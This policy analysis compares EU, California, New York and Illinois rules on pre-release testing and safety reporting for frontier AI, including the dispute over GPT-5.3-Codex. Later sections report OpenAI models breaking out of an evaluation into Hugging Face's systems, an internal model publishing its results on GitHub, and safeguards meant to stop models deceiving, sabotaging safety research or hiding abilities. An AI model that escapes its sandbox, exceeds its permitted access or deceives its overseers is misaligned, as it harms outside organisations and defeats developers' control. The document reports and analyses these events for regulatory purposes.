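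The table shows whether each of the four requires testing, sets a minimum time for it and requires publication by the release date. The first row combines the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

| Rule | In force | Testing required | Minimum testing time | Publication by release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Yes | None, but 20 business days given as an example | No, but a report to the regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
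| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Only through the company's own framework | None | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only through the company's own framework | None | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with reports and audits from January 2028 | Through the company's own framework | None known | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

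### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for severe risks. The voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The part of the code on these risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers testing in much more detail than California's or New York's law does.

A company that signs the code promises to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues use that figure as their benchmark, but it isn't a legal minimum. The code lets the time vary with the risk and with how new the method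 is, so a company could allow ten days and argue that it was rerunning familiar tests.

The company would have to make that argument to a regulator, though. Signatories to the code send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the resources, including time, that the company gave its own testers and any outside evaluators. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out how much time testers had, which journalists had to learn from anonymous sources, but the code doesn't require anyone to publish the figures.

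The code also requires tests by qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already fully assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. When outsiders test a model after release, the company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. That limit doesn't cover testing before release, and METR had no such protection when it tested OpenAI's models under nondisclosure agreements.

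A company should send the AI Office its report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published 22 days after release, would have missed even the extended deadline by one business day. The public may have to wait longer than the regulator, because the code requires companies to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce severe risks, and sets no date for it.

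Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

The AI Office may not have enough people to check the reports. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the code called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and wrote that employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. If the drug studies are right that deadlines weaken a review, a staff shortage could weaken these checks too.

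### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full text, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that commits to a particular test in its framework is legally required to run it, but a commitment to "appropriate" testing creates a similarly vague duty.

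The law's publication requirements are much stricter. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report must include the model's release date but need not include the dates of its tests.

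These rules would settle some of the earlier disputes over late and missing reports. Deployment means making a model available for others to use, whatever the company calls the release. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to claim this exemption for the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the claim would be hard to defend for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

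SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't skip a report on a model because it already has a stronger one. OpenAI gave that reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used. The law is weaker on "Pro" versions, because it requires a new report only if a model is "substantially modified", and the company decides what counts and explains how in its own framework.

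Only California's attorney general can sue, and each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The smallest company the law counts as large earns that much in less than 18 hours. If delaying a launch for a week would cost a company $10 million, a single fine would be cheaper than the delay. But the damage to its reputation might cost more, and it could be fined for several violations at once.

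SB 53 may do more for the people who run the tests. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. A complaint that one week of testing is too short would qualify only if the company's safety framework promised more time or the lack of time created such a danger. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators, because they aren't employees, or testers who go to a newspaper.

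The public may learn less about rushed testing if staff complain to the state instead of the press. The law exempts those complaints from public records requests, and the attorney general will release only anonymised summaries of them, starting in 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains almost the same rules on frameworks and reports as California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Legislators also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one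 up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

The New York law also creates an office that can write detailed rules and consider further requirements for what companies report or publish. In principle, the office could require companies to publish the dates testing began and ended, even without a new law.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028 as the start date for both the reports at release and the audits. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists the same maximum fines as New York's.

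Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

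An auditor could compare the tests a company promised in its framework with its dated records of the tests it ran. That might reveal a rushed test that nobody had complained about. But the audit is annual, so it could come months after a release. And since the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company that promised very little testing could pass.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that includes some of these ideas. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a promise, whereas in Illinois it could face a fine from 2028. The accord could still bring auditors into these companies more than a year earlier, if they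 act on it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which means it might help someone cause serious harm by hacking.

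The group, the Midas Project, argued that this rating triggered special safeguards under OpenAI's framework. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework, which had been a breach of state law since January.

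OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model. The company interprets the framework as requiring them only when a High rating for hacking occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

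Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

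Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on a model ability that it could not measure directly. A model may score low on an indirect test because testers did not draw out its full ability, so the time available for testing could affect whether a legal duty applies.

SB 53 excuses an incorrect statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework. If the case ever reaches court, a judge might therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework requires, and a sincere misreading might not be a sufficient defence.

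Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars. The attorney general's office told her it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it, but it can change the plan when it needs to.

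### A law that enforces rules the company can rewrite

OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by amending one passage of its framework before the release. SB 53 allows such changes, even if they make the framework less strict. A company that makes a significant change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It's unclear which version applies if a company changes its framework, releases a model the next day and publishes the change three weeks later.

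A company whose framework promises four weeks of testing risks a fine if it releases a model after one. If it first replaces "four weeks" with "sufficient time" and explains that automated tests have become faster, it has probably complied, even though the testing is just as short.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development seven weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law seems to permit this, since Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons. The Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

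Legal enforcement may encourage companies to promise less, because breaking a firm commitment could now bring a fine as well as embarrassment. There's no direct evidence that this motivated any of the four companies, and Anthropic gave other reasons. Approaching legal deadlines also seem to have prompted five developers to write fuller frameworks.

Companies need some room to revise their rules, because testing methods change quickly and legislators are poorly placed to decide how many days a biology test should take. The requirement that companies publish their reasons for revisions also gives critics a record of each change, which they did not always have under the voluntary system.

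The European code gives companies less freedom to weaken their frameworks. Signatories must keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art" and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of approving it, with a log of what changed and why. A company that replaced "four weeks" with "sufficient time" would have to defend the change to the AI Office. How well this works depends on the AI Office's willingness to tell a company that its framework isn't good enough.

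### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's proposed amendments

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED, a California public broadcaster. KQED says the law requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The law also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

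The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report the breakout isn't strong, because the models got out by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a way of deceiving OpenAI. Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI would have reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps such reports confidential.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes two main changes. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development.

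The first change would have legally required something that two OpenAI employees had requested months before the breach. The definition fits the Hugging Face incident closely but might leave out others. For example, the internal OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub didn't break into another organisation's systems. Neither change would set a minimum time for testing before release.

OpenAI opposed an earlier Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required safety tests on some models before release. It did not support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's description of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

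Some people suspected that the amendments would also burden OpenAI's rivals. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, argued that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford, creating a "moat" around established companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it warned the governor that start-ups often can't absorb such costs.

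The suspicion is reasonable, but SB 53 already places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the new duties had the same threshold, they would apply to OpenAI's largest competitors but not to most start-ups. Kimura's criticism is somewhat more credible because his company sells systems for controlling AI and might gain customers from stricter rules. He also said that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

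OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Congress was deadlocked, and the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. A federal law could override SB 53, so a weak one could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

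### Before and after the first laws

The EU's rules began to apply to new models in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which allows a rough comparison of releases before and after each date. The table below counts the twelve models whose report dates appear in the section on late and missing reports, plus GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Model's release | Report on the day | Report 22 or more days later | Timing unclear | No report found |
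|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to July 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No report in this small group came out late after July 2025. But all five of the later models are from OpenAI, so the table doesn't show whether Google, Meta or xAI published on time more often. The two later models without a report are both "Pro" versions, and OpenAI didn't publish separate reports for those before the laws either.

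Outside evaluators' testing windows did not improve in the same way. Before August 2025, the published figures range from six days to about three weeks. For models released between August and December 2025, they range from less than a week to about four weeks. The four-week window was for GPT-5, which METR began testing in July, before the EU's rules applied. In 2026, the figures range from three working days to 12 days at most.

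This is roughly what one would expect if companies do what the law clearly demands and little more. SB 53 sets a deadline for the report but no minimum for the testing. The European code suggests 20 business days, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. No testing windows from after that date have been published, so the effect of European enforcement on testing time is still unknown.

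Other changes in the same period could explain the figures. Models became much more capable, which gave companies more to test and more reason to be careful, but also made old test results less useful. Public incidents put pressure on companies regardless of the law. The parliamentarians' letter about Gemini came out in August 2025, the same month that the EU's rules began to apply. The delayed and cancelled releases of autumn 2026 followed the breach of Hugging Face.

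The British and American government institutes also tested models under voluntary agreements before any of these laws applied, and two of the four testing windows from 2026 are theirs. If outside testing had become longer, those agreements might have been the cause. Companies may also have changed their practices before a law took effect to prepare for it, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

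A proper comparison would need testing dates for every major model. The AI Office may already have many of these dates in the reports companies send it. It could publish average testing times without naming any company or revealing how the tests work.
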